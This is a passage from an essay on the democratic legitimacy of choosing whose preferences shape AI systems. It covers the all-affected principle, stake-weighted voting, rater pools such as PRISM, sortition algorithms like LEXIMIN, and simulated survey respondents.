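In reply, Arrhenius distinguishes a *normative ideal*, the goal by which we judge institutions, from a *decision method*, a practical way of pursuing that goal. A utilitarian, who thinks we should maximise well-being, can still tell people to keep their promises, because nobody has time to calculate the consequences of every act. Similarly, citizenship can be a good decision method when most of a decision's effects stay within the country. Citizenship then remains a useful criterion, but we need another principle to explain when to use it.

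*The All-Affected Principle* (Fung and Gray, 2024) describes people who feel they should have a say in a decision because it profoundly affects them, but who have no democratic way to influence a state they do not belong to. If a company has chatbot users in many countries but follows only the wishes of its home country, its users elsewhere are in the same position.

One approach is to have different electorates for different decisions about a chatbot. Many people understand the European Union's principle of subsidiarity to mean that decisions should be made as close to the citizen as possible. Arrhenius reads this as giving each issue to the democratic body that best matches the people it affects. How a chatbot explains Kenya's voting rules mainly concerns Kenyans, while whether it helps someone make a dangerous virus concerns everyone. Assisted dying is harder to place because its legality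 varies by country, which suggests national answers, but people travel for it and a company may train one model for all its markets. *Democratic Theory, the Boundary Problem, and Global Reform* argues instead that the boundary problem distracts from thinking about global reform. For instance, a company could perhaps give foreign users a way to complain without first settling who belongs to the ideal electorate.

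### Everyone subject to the system's decisions

Many theorists think that people should have a say in the laws that bind them. For an AI system, the equivalent group is the people it makes decisions about, such as defendants given a risk score or patients ranked by a formula for a kidney. This criterion fits the idea of legitimacy as a relation between those who hold power and those subject to it. It also corrects the main fault of counting users, which is that people like the defendant have no say.

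It is less clear how many people are subject to a law. Arrhenius mentions someone who spends two weeks a year in South Africa and has to obey its laws while she is there. Should she have some influence over its elections? He also says that Sweden's seat-belt law binds him even if he never gets into a car, because he could be prosecuted if he travelled without a belt. By that reasoning, South African law binds everyone in the world, since anyone could go there and break it. A court's risk score would similarly cover everyone who might stand trial there.

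A defender of the all-subjected principle could count only the people whom the system has assessed or is likely to assess. But this leaves out many people who have a serious complaint. A defendant's children may lose a parent to prison even though no system has scored them, and residents along the fleet's route are exposed to its pollution but receive no instructions. In *Enfranchising all subjected*, Goodin and Arrhenius (2024) reconstruct the most credible version of the principle and find serious difficulties even in that. They suggest treating it as part of the principle that everyone affected should have a say. Being subject to a decision would then be one way of being affected by it, and often an important one.

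### Everyone affected

Conitzer and colleagues assume a "stakeholder population" made up of the people an AI system will affect, and say that developers should ideally consider all of their preferences. In Arrhenius's version of the *all-affected principle*, people should have influence over a decision that affects them in a relevant way, and how much influence they should have depends on how much it affects them.

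The philosopher Robert Nozick tried to show that this leads to absurd results. In his example, four men propose to a woman, and her choice will greatly affect all of them, which would seem to give all five people a vote on whom she marries. Arrhenius replies that influence doesn't have to mean a vote. The woman can have a veto, while the men may court her with flowers and poems, which she may ignore. He also thinks some effects shouldn't earn any influence. If what you read in private makes me miserable, I still shouldn't have any power over your reading. Similarly, being upset that a chatbot writes romantic stories for other adults wouldn't give someone a say in whether it does.

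This answers Nozick, but the principle now needs a theory of which effects are relevant and what kind of influence each should give the people affected. Arrhenius says that such a theory still has to be developed. Until then, people can accept the principle and still disagree about whether the residents should have a vote, a right to be heard, or neither.

Frederick Whelan objected in 1983 that the all-affected principle is impractical because it requires a different electorate for every decision. Arrhenius agrees that nobody could run a government this way, but he thinks the principle can still be an ideal for judging practical arrangements. Whelan also asked who would decide who is affected, which is a question about who may set the procedure.

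David Miller thinks the principle is circular, because we need to know the outcome before we can say whom the decision affects. Suppose one policy would make group X 10 units better off and group Y 10 units worse off, while another would make X 5 units better off and leave Y as it was. If the second policy is chosen, Y will be no better or worse off than before, so it is unclear whether Y was entitled to a say. Arrhenius answers that we should compare the options with each other rather than with the present. Y has 10 units at stake whichever policy is chosen. In the same way, the residents have a stake in the default speed even if a slow default would leave their street as it is now.

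A related worry is that nearly any decision could affect nearly anyone. Goodin, in *Enfranchising all affected interests, and its alternatives*, supports including all affected interests, even though this seems to imply an electorate of everyone. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* argues that his expansive reading is the only coherent one, and that the principle then cannot draw boundaries, which was its original purpose. Arrhenius would count only those with something at stake in the options under consideration, or weight each person's influence by the probability that the decision will affect them. Most of humanity would then have almost no influence on most decisions.

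His solution gives extra power to whoever lists the options. People who want no cars on their street may have little at stake if the operator offers only a fast default and a slow one, but they would have a great deal at stake if it added a car-free option.

### Influence in proportion to stakes

In *Democracy and Proportionality*, Brighouse and Fleurbaey propose that each person's power in any decision should be proportional to their stake in it. They think equal votes are right for general elections because citizens have roughly equal stakes in them. When stakes are very unequal, equal votes let people with little at stake overrule people with a lot to lose.

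*The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes* (Angell and Huseby, 2020) gives an example in which three people vote on three proposals. Each proposal matters immensely to a different person, who is in favour, and very little to the other two, who are against. With equal votes, all three proposals fail by two to one. Now suppose that on each proposal the person in favour has 10 units at stake and each of the others has 1. If votes are proportional to stakes, every proposal passes by 10 to 2, and each person gets the result that matters most to them.

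Brighouse and Fleurbaey also prove a theorem about such votes. Let *I*<sub>i</sub>(*x*) measure how well option *x* serves the interests of person *i*. In a choice between *x* and *y*, that person's vote has the weight

$$w_i(x,y)=|f(I_i(x))-f(I_i(y))|$$

where *f* is a function that can give extra importance to people who are badly off. If *f* is the square root, for instance, raising someone from 0 to 1 counts as much as raising someone from 9 to 16. The theorem is that if everyone votes for whatever serves their interests better, the weighted majority will always prefer the option with the higher total of *f*(*I*<sub>i</sub>). The proof is short. The votes for *x* add up to what its supporters gain from it, the votes for *y* add up to what the others lose, and *x* wins when the gains are greater.

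One consequence is that majorities can no longer go round in a circle. The three raters who disagreed about assisted dying produced such a circle with equal votes. Here is one invented set of stakes that fits their rankings:

| Rater | A: decline | B: set out both sides | C: give an opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| Y | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| Z | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 12 | 14 | 7 |

If the badly off are given no extra weight, B beats A by 5 to 3. X and Z both prefer A, but they have only 1 and 2 units at stake, while Y, who prefers B, has 5. B beats C by 10 to 3, and A beats C by 10 to 5. The ranking is therefore B, A, C, the same order as the totals.

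The theorem depends on someone being able to compare one person's stakes with another's. Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue that a vote would still be needed, because we can know how much a decision matters to someone without knowing which way they want it to go. For example, an operator can measure the traffic noise at each house without knowing which residents like fast cars. It should measure each house separately if it can, because the differences can change the result. Suppose 15 of the residents who want slow cars live beside the road and each have twice a passenger's stake, while the other 45 residents still have a quarter of a passenger's stake. Slow now wins by 48.25 to 33.

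Weighting votes by stakes gives considerable power to whoever estimates the stakes. People have a reason to exaggerate their own, and an operator can choose weights that suit it. Rough estimates can still improve on equal votes when stakes differ widely. In the OPTN exercise on kidneys, hospital professionals greatly outnumbered patients. A patient waiting for a kidney has far more at stake than a typical professional, so weighting by stakes would have moved the pooled result towards the patients.

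Angell and Huseby concede that some rich people would have more influence than some poor people, but they argue that the size of an interest doesn't depend on the amount of money involved. A small community about to lose a place that is central to its way of life may have more at stake than a billionaire with a large investment. Robert Goodin and Ana Tanasoca avoid this inequality by giving everyone the same total voting power to divide among the decisions that affect them. But someone whose life depends on many decisions then has less voting power to use on each one. Angell and Huseby think this neglects the reason people should have votes, which is to give them some control over their own lives.

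Angell and Huseby also object to Brighouse and Fleurbaey's proposal to let a theory of social justice set the weights. They say this would give a disadvantaged person whom a decision barely affects more say than a better-off person whose plans depend on it. That doesn't follow from the formula. A person with nothing at stake gets a weight of zero however poor they are, and a small disadvantage makes little difference unless *f* strongly favours the worst-off. Their better objection is that people disagree about justice, and the choice of *f* builds one view of it into the vote. A developer who weights users by stakes has to defend that choice too.

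### Those competent to judge

Arrhenius points out that if the reason for voting is that crowds judge wisely, the electorate should consist of people who are more likely than chance to be right, whether or not the decision affects them. John Stuart Mill similarly proposed giving educated people extra votes. An AI developer applies the same idea when it lets only doctors rate medical answers.

Brighouse and Fleurbaey reject Mill's scheme because technical knowledge does not give anyone a right to represent other people's interests. Traffic engineers can tell us how much pollution a fast default will add, but they have no special insight into how many minutes of travel time cleaner air is worth. They can still influence the result by explaining the facts, which is legitimate because voters decide whether to accept their reasons.

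Competence is a better criterion when everyone wants the same thing and only the facts are in doubt. Brighouse and Fleurbaey accept that giving more power to the better informed may be reasonable in that case. So a developer could let doctors judge whether a chatbot states the right dose of a drug, and let a wider group judge how it should talk to a dying patient.

Requiring a minimum level of competence is also different from giving experts extra votes. Brighouse and Fleurbaey would treat everyone above the minimum equally, partly because publicly ruling that some adults have poor moral judgment would humiliate those adults. Excluding children by age is acceptable because nearly everyone eventually passes the age threshold and being below it carries no stigma.

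### Having interests and having opinions

Considering someone's interests is different from counting their opinions. A baby on the fleet's route has an interest in clean air but no opinion about traffic, and the operator can protect the baby's lungs without a vote. Brighouse and Fleurbaey build their theory on this difference. Their basic principle is that everyone's interests should be effectively represented in proportion to their stakes. They add that people should represent themselves whenever they can, out of respect for their autonomy.

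That addition matters for legitimacy. A developer that studied what is good for its adult users but never asked them anything would be like the investor managing a friend's money. Considering people's interests is the best we can do for those who cannot speak for themselves, but it does not give those who can the say they are entitled to.

Baum uses the same distinction to define social choice. An AI system designed to do what is good for people is not following social choice ethics, because people may value things besides their own good. Beings who have values therefore have standing in his sense. This leaves unclear how to treat beings who have interests but no values that anyone can record, as in several of his hard cases.

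### People who want to do harm

Baum asks whether serial killers and other very bad people should have standing, since they might, for example, train self-driving cars to drive dangerously. Some democracies take the vote away from convicted felons. But a designer who wants to exclude antisocial people has to define them. Michel Foucault showed how much ideas of madness have changed over time, and a definition written today could be just as wrong as the earlier ones.

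Excluding a harmful preference is easier to justify than excluding the person who holds it. Angell and Huseby assume that any reasonable all-affected principle must filter out offensive interests, such as an interest in harming others. If a man wants fast cars because they frighten cyclists, that wish doesn't count, but his need to get to work on time still counts in full. Brighouse and Fleurbaey similarly argue that criminals keep a stake in political decisions, especially those that will affect them after their release, and that taking away their vote is usually unjustified.

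This is harder in practice than in theory, because a developer can't tell from a vote for "fast" why the person chose it. The developer can ask for reasons and filter out some of them, though people may lie. It can also remove certain options from the ballot, such as cars that frighten cyclists. Either way, the developer relies on its own judgment about what counts as harm. If most people held the harmful preference, the filter would overrule the majority, and the developer would have to justify it on grounds other than the vote count.

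### Children, future people and animals

About a quarter of all people are under 15. Baum thinks excluding them may do limited damage as long as their parents count, because parents care a great deal about their children. Considering children's interests through adults solves much of the problem, and older children can gain a say of their own as they become more competent. Brighouse and Fleurbaey trust parents to judge a child's short-term interests but think the whole electorate can represent children's long-term political interests, so they don't conclude that parents should have extra votes.

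Some information is still lost when adults speak for young people. Baum notes that young people tend to be more accepting of gay, bisexual and transgender people than older people are, which could matter for a chatbot that talks to teenagers. Even well-meaning adults might misjudge what is good for a gay teenager. A 15-year-old can say what they think of a chatbot's answer, so there is good reason to ask them, even without giving them a full vote.

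Future people will have interests, but no one can collect their opinions now. Baum cites the economist Stephen Marglin, who took it as an axiom that a democratic government reflects only the preferences of its present members. On that view, a developer who consults only living people makes no mistake. Baum thinks leaving out future people could be an extreme injustice, because they may vastly outnumber the living, who tend to give them too little weight.

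If we count the interests of people not yet born, there may be enough of them to outweigh the passengers and residents. Fast won the earlier vote by 33 to 22. If the fleet's emissions will slightly harm 1,200 future people, and each has a hundredth of a passenger's stake, together they add 12 to the slow side, which then wins by 34 to 33. A million such people would add 10,000, and the passengers' and residents' votes would no longer affect the result. Adjusting for uncertainty would reduce these numbers, but a fleet whose emissions last for centuries could still affect enough people to decide the vote.

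Brighouse and Fleurbaey would have today's voters represent the interests of future generations. They think it would be insulting, and perhaps self-fulfilling, to design institutions on the assumption that voters don't care about them. But the voters in the fleet example also want to get to work quickly. If they undervalue the future, as Baum expects, asking them to represent it will not correct the error. Separate trustees might do better, but someone would still have to decide how much weight to give them. The distinction between interests and opinions gives us a way to include future people, but it doesn't settle how much they should count.

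It is even harder to count beings who will exist only if a decision goes a certain way. Baum mentions "posthumans", people greatly enhanced by technology. A poll found that most Americans opposed a range of enhancements, so an AI system that followed only the wishes of present humans might prevent posthumans from ever existing. If posthumans have standing before they exist, their supposed wish to be born could count against what living people want. We can avoid this by counting only those who will exist whatever we decide, but that would also leave out many ordinary future people, since large decisions change who gets born.

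Animals are an easier case, because many can suffer but none can answer a survey. Baum discusses robots that manage livestock. If such a robot learns its values only from people, it may continue the cruelty of factory farming, or make it worse by replacing a sympathetic farmhand and following management's priorities. If the cattle also count, the robot may find ways to treat them better without reducing the food supply, though in an extreme case it might conclude that it should release them. Conitzer and colleagues suggest that dedicated representatives could act for small children and animals. If we consider animals' interests, we don't need to ask what ethical views they hold, but we still have to decide which animals have interests and how to weigh a cow's suffering against the price of beef.

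### AI systems that can be copied

The legal scholar F. Patrick Hubbard argues that an AI system deserves legal standing if it can interact with others in complex ways, is conscious of itself and can pursue the good of a group. Baum thinks the bar for counting in a social choice should, if anything, be lower, because people's values can count even if they can't function in a courtroom. Roman Yampolskiy argues instead that we should never build machines that merit standing. Baum replies that this could mean giving up some of the most capable and useful systems.

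Copying makes the choice much harder. When everyone in the fleet example had an equal vote, slow won by 58 to 42. If an AI system that prefers fast cars also had a vote, its owner could run 17 copies and win by 59 to 58. According to Baum, letting every copy vote could give them control of the process, but denying them a vote only because they would win resembles apartheid South Africa, where a white minority kept the vote from a black majority. Baum also points out that one attack that changes the values of a mass-produced system may change a very large number of votes at once.

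The distinction between interests and opinions helps with some of these systems. A program might state opinions about traffic and defend them well even though nothing could go better or worse for it. It would then have opinions but no interests, the reverse of the baby. If only those with something at stake should have a say, the program gets no vote, however many copies its owner makes. It can still give people reasons, as an expert does, and people can decide whether to accept them.

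If the copies do have welfare, the distinction no longer helps. Each copy could suffer separately, so 17 copies would have 17 sets of interests, and considering those interests would give the copies as much weight as giving each a vote would. We could count identical opinions only once, but we don't do that to people who agree.

It may be better to restrict the deliberate creation of voters. Baum mentions governments that have promoted births or forcibly sterilised people to change the make-up of a population. He adds that AI systems could be even easier to multiply, since they might only need copying onto new hardware. An organiser could count only those who existed before it announced the vote. That would stop anyone from adding voters after the announcement, but an owner who expected later votes could make copies in advance. A longer-term rule would have to limit how many copies anyone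 may create, or how much influence a group of copies may gain from its size. If the copies have interests, they could reasonably object to such a limit, especially if humans had set it without them.

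## Choosing the people who are actually asked

The operator of the self-driving fleet could ask all 100 passengers and residents which default speed they want, but a company whose chatbot has millions of users has to choose which of them to ask. Conitzer and colleagues suggest looking for a smaller group whose feedback would produce roughly the same system as everyone's would. This is a sensible test of accuracy, but even if a group passes it, the people left out can still ask why its members should speak for them. The developer's answer depends on how it chose the group.

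### Hired raters and volunteers

So far developers have mostly hired raters through crowdwork sites and contracting firms, such as Mechanical Turk and Scale AI. These raters are easy to train, and a company can check their work. But the company can defend its choice of raters only by pointing to the quality of their work, which doesn't explain why they should speak for the public.

*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) reports that many preference judgments come from a very small pool of people, sometimes from inside the developer's organisation. Anthropic's public dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness, for example, contains 169,352 comparisons made by only 115 people, an average of nearly 1,500 each, according to *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025). All the comparisons were in English, each prompt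 went to one person, and the data don't show who judged what. Developers of current commercial models may use larger and more varied groups of raters, but outsiders usually can't check.

Some feedback comes from volunteers. On the website Chatbot Arena, anyone can compare answers from two anonymous models, but those who do are probably people who enjoy testing chatbots.

Halpern and colleagues explain why a small pool of raters can seem good enough. Standard training methods treat raters as interchangeable and their disagreements as noise around a shared judgment. If that were right, it would hardly matter which 40 people a company hired. The assumption may be nearly right when raters check a summary for mistakes, but it poorly describes people who disagree about assisted dying.

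### What changes when other people answer

In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) collected data that researchers can use to test whether raters are interchangeable. They recruited 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, through the online research platform Prolific. Each participant first described their background, their values and how they thought an AI system should behave. Most then held six conversations with chatbots: two on any topic they liked, two on something important to them and two on something controversial. Up to four of 21 models answered each opening message, and the participant rated every answer on a slider. Because each of the 8,011 conversations is linked to a participant's profile, researchers can select different groups of participants and see how the results change.

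The ranking of the models changed a good deal depending on where participants lived. Compared with the overall ranking, one model dropped seven places among participants in Asia, and another rose seven in Africa. Some of this may be chance, since even random groups of 100 often disagreed about the top ten. Some may also be because people in different places ask about different things. But Kirk and colleagues found that people who asked nearly the same question, such as whether God exists, still preferred different answers.

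In another experiment, the researchers let a small group choose its favourite model and then checked how well that model suited everyone else. Smaller groups were more likely to choose a model that the wider population rated poorly. In the United States, all-male groups made worse choices for the population than mixed groups of the same size. Groups of 100 white people made slightly better choices for the population as a whole than mixed groups did, but worse choices for people who weren't white. A developer who looked only at average satisfaction would therefore have preferred the all-white group. No choice could have pleased everyone. Even the most popular model would have been an American participant's favourite only 45% of the time when shown beside three randomly chosen others.

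For this experiment the researchers used *quota samples* from the United States and Britain, with about 300 people in each country matched to the census by age, gender and ethnicity. A developer with a quota sample can tell the people left out that the sample resembles them in the matched characteristics, but can't promise that it resembles them in other ways. Everyone in PRISM, for example, was an English speaker who did paid tasks online. The full PRISM dataset is less balanced than the two national samples. Over 65% of its participants are white and over 40% come from the United States or Britain (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026, *PLURAL*).

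Zhang and colleagues, most of them at Meta, went further with national samples. The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, matched by education and region as well as age and gender. Participants chose among four answers to everyday requests. The researchers had prepared three of the answers to differ in values, for instance with one traditional, one secular and one in between. Preferences varied widely within every country. The researchers gave the same requests to 21 language models, whose answers in English were nearly all secular and favoured self-expression over security. These answers matched only 41% of people's preferences.

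So recruiting varied people isn't enough. If some grieving users would like a chatbot to speak to their faith but every answer on offer is secular, their choices can't reveal that preference. Zhang and colleagues tested this with PRISM's prompts, using an AI judge in place of people. When the judge picked the more traditional of PRISM's original answers, training on its choices hardly changed a model. When the researchers instead told a model to write four answers with diverse values, training worked much better, and the judge preferred the retrained model's answers to the original's in about 70–90% of cases. Because the same judge chose the training answers and marked the results, the experiment shows the effect of changing the answers on offer, not how real people would choose among them.

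Zhang and colleagues used this method to build the Community Alignment dataset. It contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 hired annotators in the same five countries, and two thirds are not in English. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so anyone can see where annotators disagreed. Among older resources, GlobalOpinionQA mainly records how answers are distributed in each country, whereas PRISM keeps details about each participant, according to *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026).

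### Drawing lots among volunteers

Choosing people by lottery, or sortition, lets an organiser tell those left out that they could have been picked too. The best-known use is the *citizens' assembly*, a panel of ordinary people who meet to discuss a policy question. Organisers usually invite thousands of people at random and then draw the panel from those who volunteer. *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies* (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, 2021) reports that typically only 2–5% respond. Graduates, among others, are more likely to accept, so organisers set quotas, for example requiring a panel of 40 to include between 19 and 21 women.

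Quotas make the panel look more like the population, but they can prevent volunteers from having equal chances of being chosen. Suppose ten people volunteer for a two-person panel on chatbots. The panel must have one graduate and one non-graduate, and one person who uses chatbots and one who doesn't.

| Volunteers | Number | Chance each, filling the scarcest places first | Chance each, with LEXIMIN |
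|---|---|---|---|
| Graduates who use chatbots | 6 | 8.3% | 12.5% |
| Graduates who don't | 2 | 25% | 12.5% |
| Non-graduate who does | 1 | 50% | 25% |
| Non-graduate who doesn't | 1 | 50% | 75% |

The ten people can't all have the same chance of getting one of the two places. Equal chances would be 20% each, which adds up to 120% for the six graduates who use chatbots. But at most one of those six can sit on the panel, so their chances can't add up to more than 100%.

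An organiser might fill the hardest places first. Non-graduates are scarcest, so the organiser picks one of the two at random, then adds a graduate with the opposite chatbot habit. Each of the six then has only a one in twelve chance of being chosen.

LEXIMIN, the algorithm that Flanigan and colleagues designed, makes the lowest chance any person has of being selected as high as possible, then the second lowest, and so on. In this example, eight panels meet the quotas, and LEXIMIN picks each panel with a probability of one in eight, so everyone has at least a one in eight chance of being selected. No lottery could raise that minimum, because eight graduates are competing for one place.

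A real pool has far too many possible panels to list, so the algorithm starts with a few and works out the fairest lottery over them. It then adds whichever panel would improve the lottery most and repeats this until no new panel would help. Finally, it draws one panel from that lottery.

Flanigan and colleagues compared LEXIMIN with LEGACY, an older method that picks people one at a time, on ten real pools of volunteers. In one pool, 1,727 people had volunteered for 110 places, so equal chances would have been 6.4%. LEGACY gave at least one of them a chance of no more than 0.03%, while LEXIMIN gave everyone at least 2.6%. The people who did worst under LEGACY had many traits that were over-represented among the volunteers. Such people volunteer more often, but not often enough to make up for their low chances of being picked from the pool. In a typical pool, they would have to volunteer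 over 100 times as often as the average person, which is impossible when the average person volunteers 2–5% of the time.

For an assembly in Michigan, organisers turned the algorithm's result into a list of 1,000 panels and used lottery machines to draw a three-digit number to choose one. Volunteers could check their chances of being selected by counting how many of the panels they were on.

LEXIMIN does not limit how high the highest chances can be, so people can gain by lying. If one of the six graduates who use chatbots falsely says she has no degree and never uses chatbots, her chance rises from 12.5% to about 36%. *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* (2024) describes this weakness. It also finds that the opposite rule, which keeps the highest chance as low as possible, often leaves many people with no chance. In the example, the opposite rule would allow a lottery that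 gave one of the six graduates a 50% chance and the other five none. *Maximally Random Sortition* (2026) proposes making the draw as random as the quotas allow. If there are no other constraints, every permitted panel is then equally likely, and organisers have to defend only their quotas, not a measure of fairness as well. In this example, the method gives the same lottery as LEXIMIN, but in general the two differ.

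Quotas also protect only the groups they name. *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition* (2020) points out that a panel with the right share of women and the right share of young people may still have too few young women. *Boosting Sortition via Proportional Representation* (2024) explains that adding a quota for every combination soon becomes impossible, because the number of combinations grows exponentially. Eight yes-or-no traits make 256 combinations, more than the number of seats on any of the ten panels Flanigan and colleagues studied. And organisers can't set a quota for a trait they never recorded, such as fear of AI, which may make people especially keen to join a panel about it.

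An equal lottery gives people equal chances of having influence, but only those selected have any, and the public can't vote them out. If a panel's decisions were binding, its members would temporarily have the kind of unaccountable power over everyone else that Stone and Mittelstadt warn about. Choosing a panel by lottery is easier to defend when the panel advises a body that answers to the public. In Ireland, the legislature commissioned the assemblies whose work led to same-sex marriage and legal abortion, and voters made the final decisions in referendums.

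### Elected representatives, delegates and proxies

People who elect representatives can also replace them. Conitzer and colleagues suggest that those affected by an AI system could elect an assembly under a proportional voting rule. A company would have trouble organising this because it would need a list of everyone entitled to vote and candidates willing to campaign about how a chatbot should behave. If only one person in a hundred voted, the assembly would represent the most interested people, much as Chatbot Arena does.

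Conitzer and colleagues also mention *liquid democracy*, in which people can cast their own vote or give it to someone else, who can pass it on. A user might give a doctor her vote on medical answers and keep her vote on politics. If she can take it back at any time, the doctor votes with her permission, which survey respondents don't have from the people they are taken to represent. The drawback is that votes can pile up. If 60 of 100 votes end up with one famous commentator, the commentator wins every majority decision. Some of the 60 voters may not know who holds their vote, because they gave it to a friend who passed it on.

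Babies and cattle can't give anyone permission to represent them, so the best proxy is one who understands their interests well and has no strong reason to act against them. By this test a parent is usually a good proxy for a baby, but a livestock manager is a poor proxy for cattle, because treating them better may cost money. Somebody else also has to appoint the proxy and be able to dismiss a bad one, as courts do with guardians.

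### Simulated respondents

Developers can also use a language model to predict what people would say instead of asking them. Agarwal and colleagues combined the two approaches to make PLURAL. They took 100 respondents from each of 20 countries in the Integrated Values Survey, which covers 156,658 people in 92 countries. Language models then turned each person's answers into invented requests to a chatbot, each with one reply the person would supposedly prefer and one they would not. For instance, someone who had told an interviewer that children should learn obedience might "prefer" a chatbot that advises a parent to be firm. The respondents never saw any of the roughly 500,000 comparisons.

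The invented comparisons kept much of the information in the survey answers. In a test with five countries, a simple classifier identified a respondent's country 78% of the time from the comparisons, against 89% from the survey answers. The researchers also asked 176 people in India, Brazil and Japan to compare replies from models trained on PLURAL with replies from other models. Participants tended to find the PLURAL replies more typical of their country's values. This doesn't show that they preferred those replies, since people can recognise a view as typical of their country and still disagree with it.

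A guide to *synthetic respondents* distinguishes simulating the distribution of a group's answers from building a "digital twin" of one person. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1000 People*, Park built digital twins of 1,052 people from interviews about their lives. On questions from the General Social Survey, the simulations matched people's answers 85% as well as people matched their own answers two weeks later. If people repeat 80% of their answers, for example, the simulation gets about 68% right. A later abstract of the paper reports 86% when the model has both an interview and survey answers, and 74% when it has only demographic facts. This suggests that facts such as age and race leave out a fair amount of what a person thinks.

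Simulation errors are more harmful when they affect unusual views, because those are the views a developer is most likely to miss. Qin, Li and Cheng (2026), in *Restoring Heterogeneity in LLM-based Social Simulation*, warn that simulations often reduce a varied group to an "average persona". Researchers are still working on accuracy. *Learning to Simulate Individuals from Macro Social Signals* (2026) uses PRISM and Community Alignment to check predictions about individuals. Marlar and Ritter, in *Gallup Begins Research on Simulated Responses*, say that Gallup is running its own tests of the method.

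### Consulting simulated people for every answer

Milli and colleagues (2026), in *For Questions of Ought, AI Could Use Some SAGE Advice*, propose that a chatbot consult simulated people while answering a question, a method they call *simulation-augmented generation* (SAGE). If a user asks whether assisted dying is wrong, the model first picks a suitable population, such as people in the user's country, though the user may be able to change this choice. It then collects answers from simulations of individuals in that population and combines them into a reply. The reply also shows who was consulted and how representative it is. The aim is to help users form their own opinion by showing them what others think.

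Running thousands of simulations for every question would be slow, so Kraiczy, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *Social Choice Foundations for Simulation-Augmented Generation*, study how to choose a few of them fairly. Their standard gives each group a share of the answers in proportion to its size. For example, with 1,000 simulated people and room for ten answers, a group of 200 is entitled to two. If all 200 would rate some omitted answer at least 0.8, at least two of the chosen answers must each get 0.8 or more from someone in the group. But up to 99 of the 200 could still rate every chosen answer below 0.8.

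The standard can also hold approximately for a whole population when the simulations cover only a random sample of it. Let *N* be the size of the population, *k* the number of answers, δ the chance that the guarantee fails, and ε the extra share of the population a group needs before it has a claim. The sample then needs

$$n=\left\lceil\frac{1}{2\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{2kN}{\delta}\right\rceil$$

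people. For 8 billion people, ten answers, a 5% chance of failure and an ε of 3 percentage points, this comes to about 16,000. (Kraiczy and colleagues give roughly 9,000, which fits an ε of 4 points instead.) A country of 80 million would still need about 13,400. So the number of simulations is manageable even for the whole world, but someone has to find that many real people at random and learn enough about each to simulate them. If only 2–5% agree to take part, the sample will have the same problem as a citizens' assembly.

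The guarantee also depends on how accurate the simulations are. Kraiczy and colleagues treat each answer as a direction in space, and a person likes an answer less the further it points from their ideal. The rating is the cosine of the angle between the two, so 1 is perfect and 0 means that the answer has nothing to do with what the person wants. Suppose everyone in a large enough group has an ideal within an angle β of some omitted answer. The group's share of the chosen answers must then each lie within

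$$\beta+2\alpha+4\eta$$

of some member's ideal. Here α is the largest gap between any person's ideal and their simulation's answer, and η is the largest error made by a cheaper program that decides which simulations to run. If β is 20°, α is 10° and η is 5°, the total is 60°, and the guaranteed rating falls from 0.94 to 0.5. If α is 35°, the guaranteed rating is 0 even when the cheaper program makes no errors.

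The worst simulation in the pool determines α, so we can't tell from an average such as Park's 85% whether α is small enough. Kraiczy and colleagues couldn't measure α because they had no access to people's true preferences, so in their experiments they treated the simulations' answers as correct. One experiment used simulations of 310 Americans who had discussed the campus protests of 2024, and the other used simulations of Reddit users who judge strangers' personal disputes. Their method represented the pool of simulations better than random choice did, though less reliably as the number of answers grew. We still don't know whether the simulations represented the people.

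### Predicting people and asking them

Even a perfect simulation would leave a question about legitimacy. The investor in the earlier example would not gain the right to manage her friend's money by predicting the friend's every choice. Similarly, a simulation can predict that someone would agree to a rule, but it can't agree on their behalf. A real participant can also refuse to take part, complain that the question is unfair, or insist on being told what happened to their answer. A person whose views a company only simulates has not been asked, and Kirk and colleagues write that effective participation requires "being asked and being heard".

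Supporters of simulation can point out that an ordinary survey doesn't ask most people either. If a company consults 1,000 users out of 100 million, it is predicting everyone else's views from those 1,000 answers. This is a good reply to the claim that the people in a sample speak for the public simply because they are real. But showing that surveys have limited authority doesn't establish any for simulations. Unlike a simulation, a lottery gives everyone a chance to take part, and an election lets people choose who does.

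How much this matters depends on what the simulations are for. A developer could reasonably use them to identify which groups a draft rule might upset, and then ask those groups. SAGE needs less authority than a rule, because users can ignore the opinions it shows them. But someone still has to choose the default population, and that choice could make a view on assisted dying look normal or eccentric. The disclosure also has to be exact, because a chatbot that claims to have consulted 1,000 Americans, when it has consulted simulations of them, gives its user a false reason to trust the answer.

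## What people are asked, and what their answers reveal

People who help decide how a chatbot discusses assisted dying can answer only the questions the developer asks them. The developer might show them two replies and ask which is better, or ask whether chatbots should give moral opinions at all, or how often this one should decline to answer. Even if everyone answers honestly, the decision can depend on which question was asked.

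### Who writes the list of options

An organ network can ask the public about single cases, principles or whole policies. In a single case, people choose between two patients. A principle might be that past drinking shouldn't count against anyone. A policy is a complete set of weights for factors such as urgency and waiting time. Cases are the easiest to judge, but somebody then has to work out a general rule from the choices. Principles are already general, but two people can agree that waiting time should count and still disagree about most pairs of patients. A policy leaves the least to interpretation, but few people can foresee how a weight of 0.6 on urgency would affect thousands of patients.

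Asking the question at a different level can change the result. Suppose three raters agree that a chatbot should give its opinion on assisted dying only if it understands the arguments well enough and its opinion won't pressure vulnerable users.

| Rater | Does it understand the arguments? | Is it safe for vulnerable users? | Should it give an opinion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Y | Yes | No | No |
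| Z | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the developer asks about the two conditions, a majority accepts each of them and the chatbot gives opinions. But if the developer asks directly whether the chatbot should give opinions, a majority says no, even though no rater has contradicted themselves. Conitzer and colleagues mention such logically inconsistent conclusions as a known result of combining judgments naively. A developer who already knows roughly what people think could get either result by choosing which question to ask.

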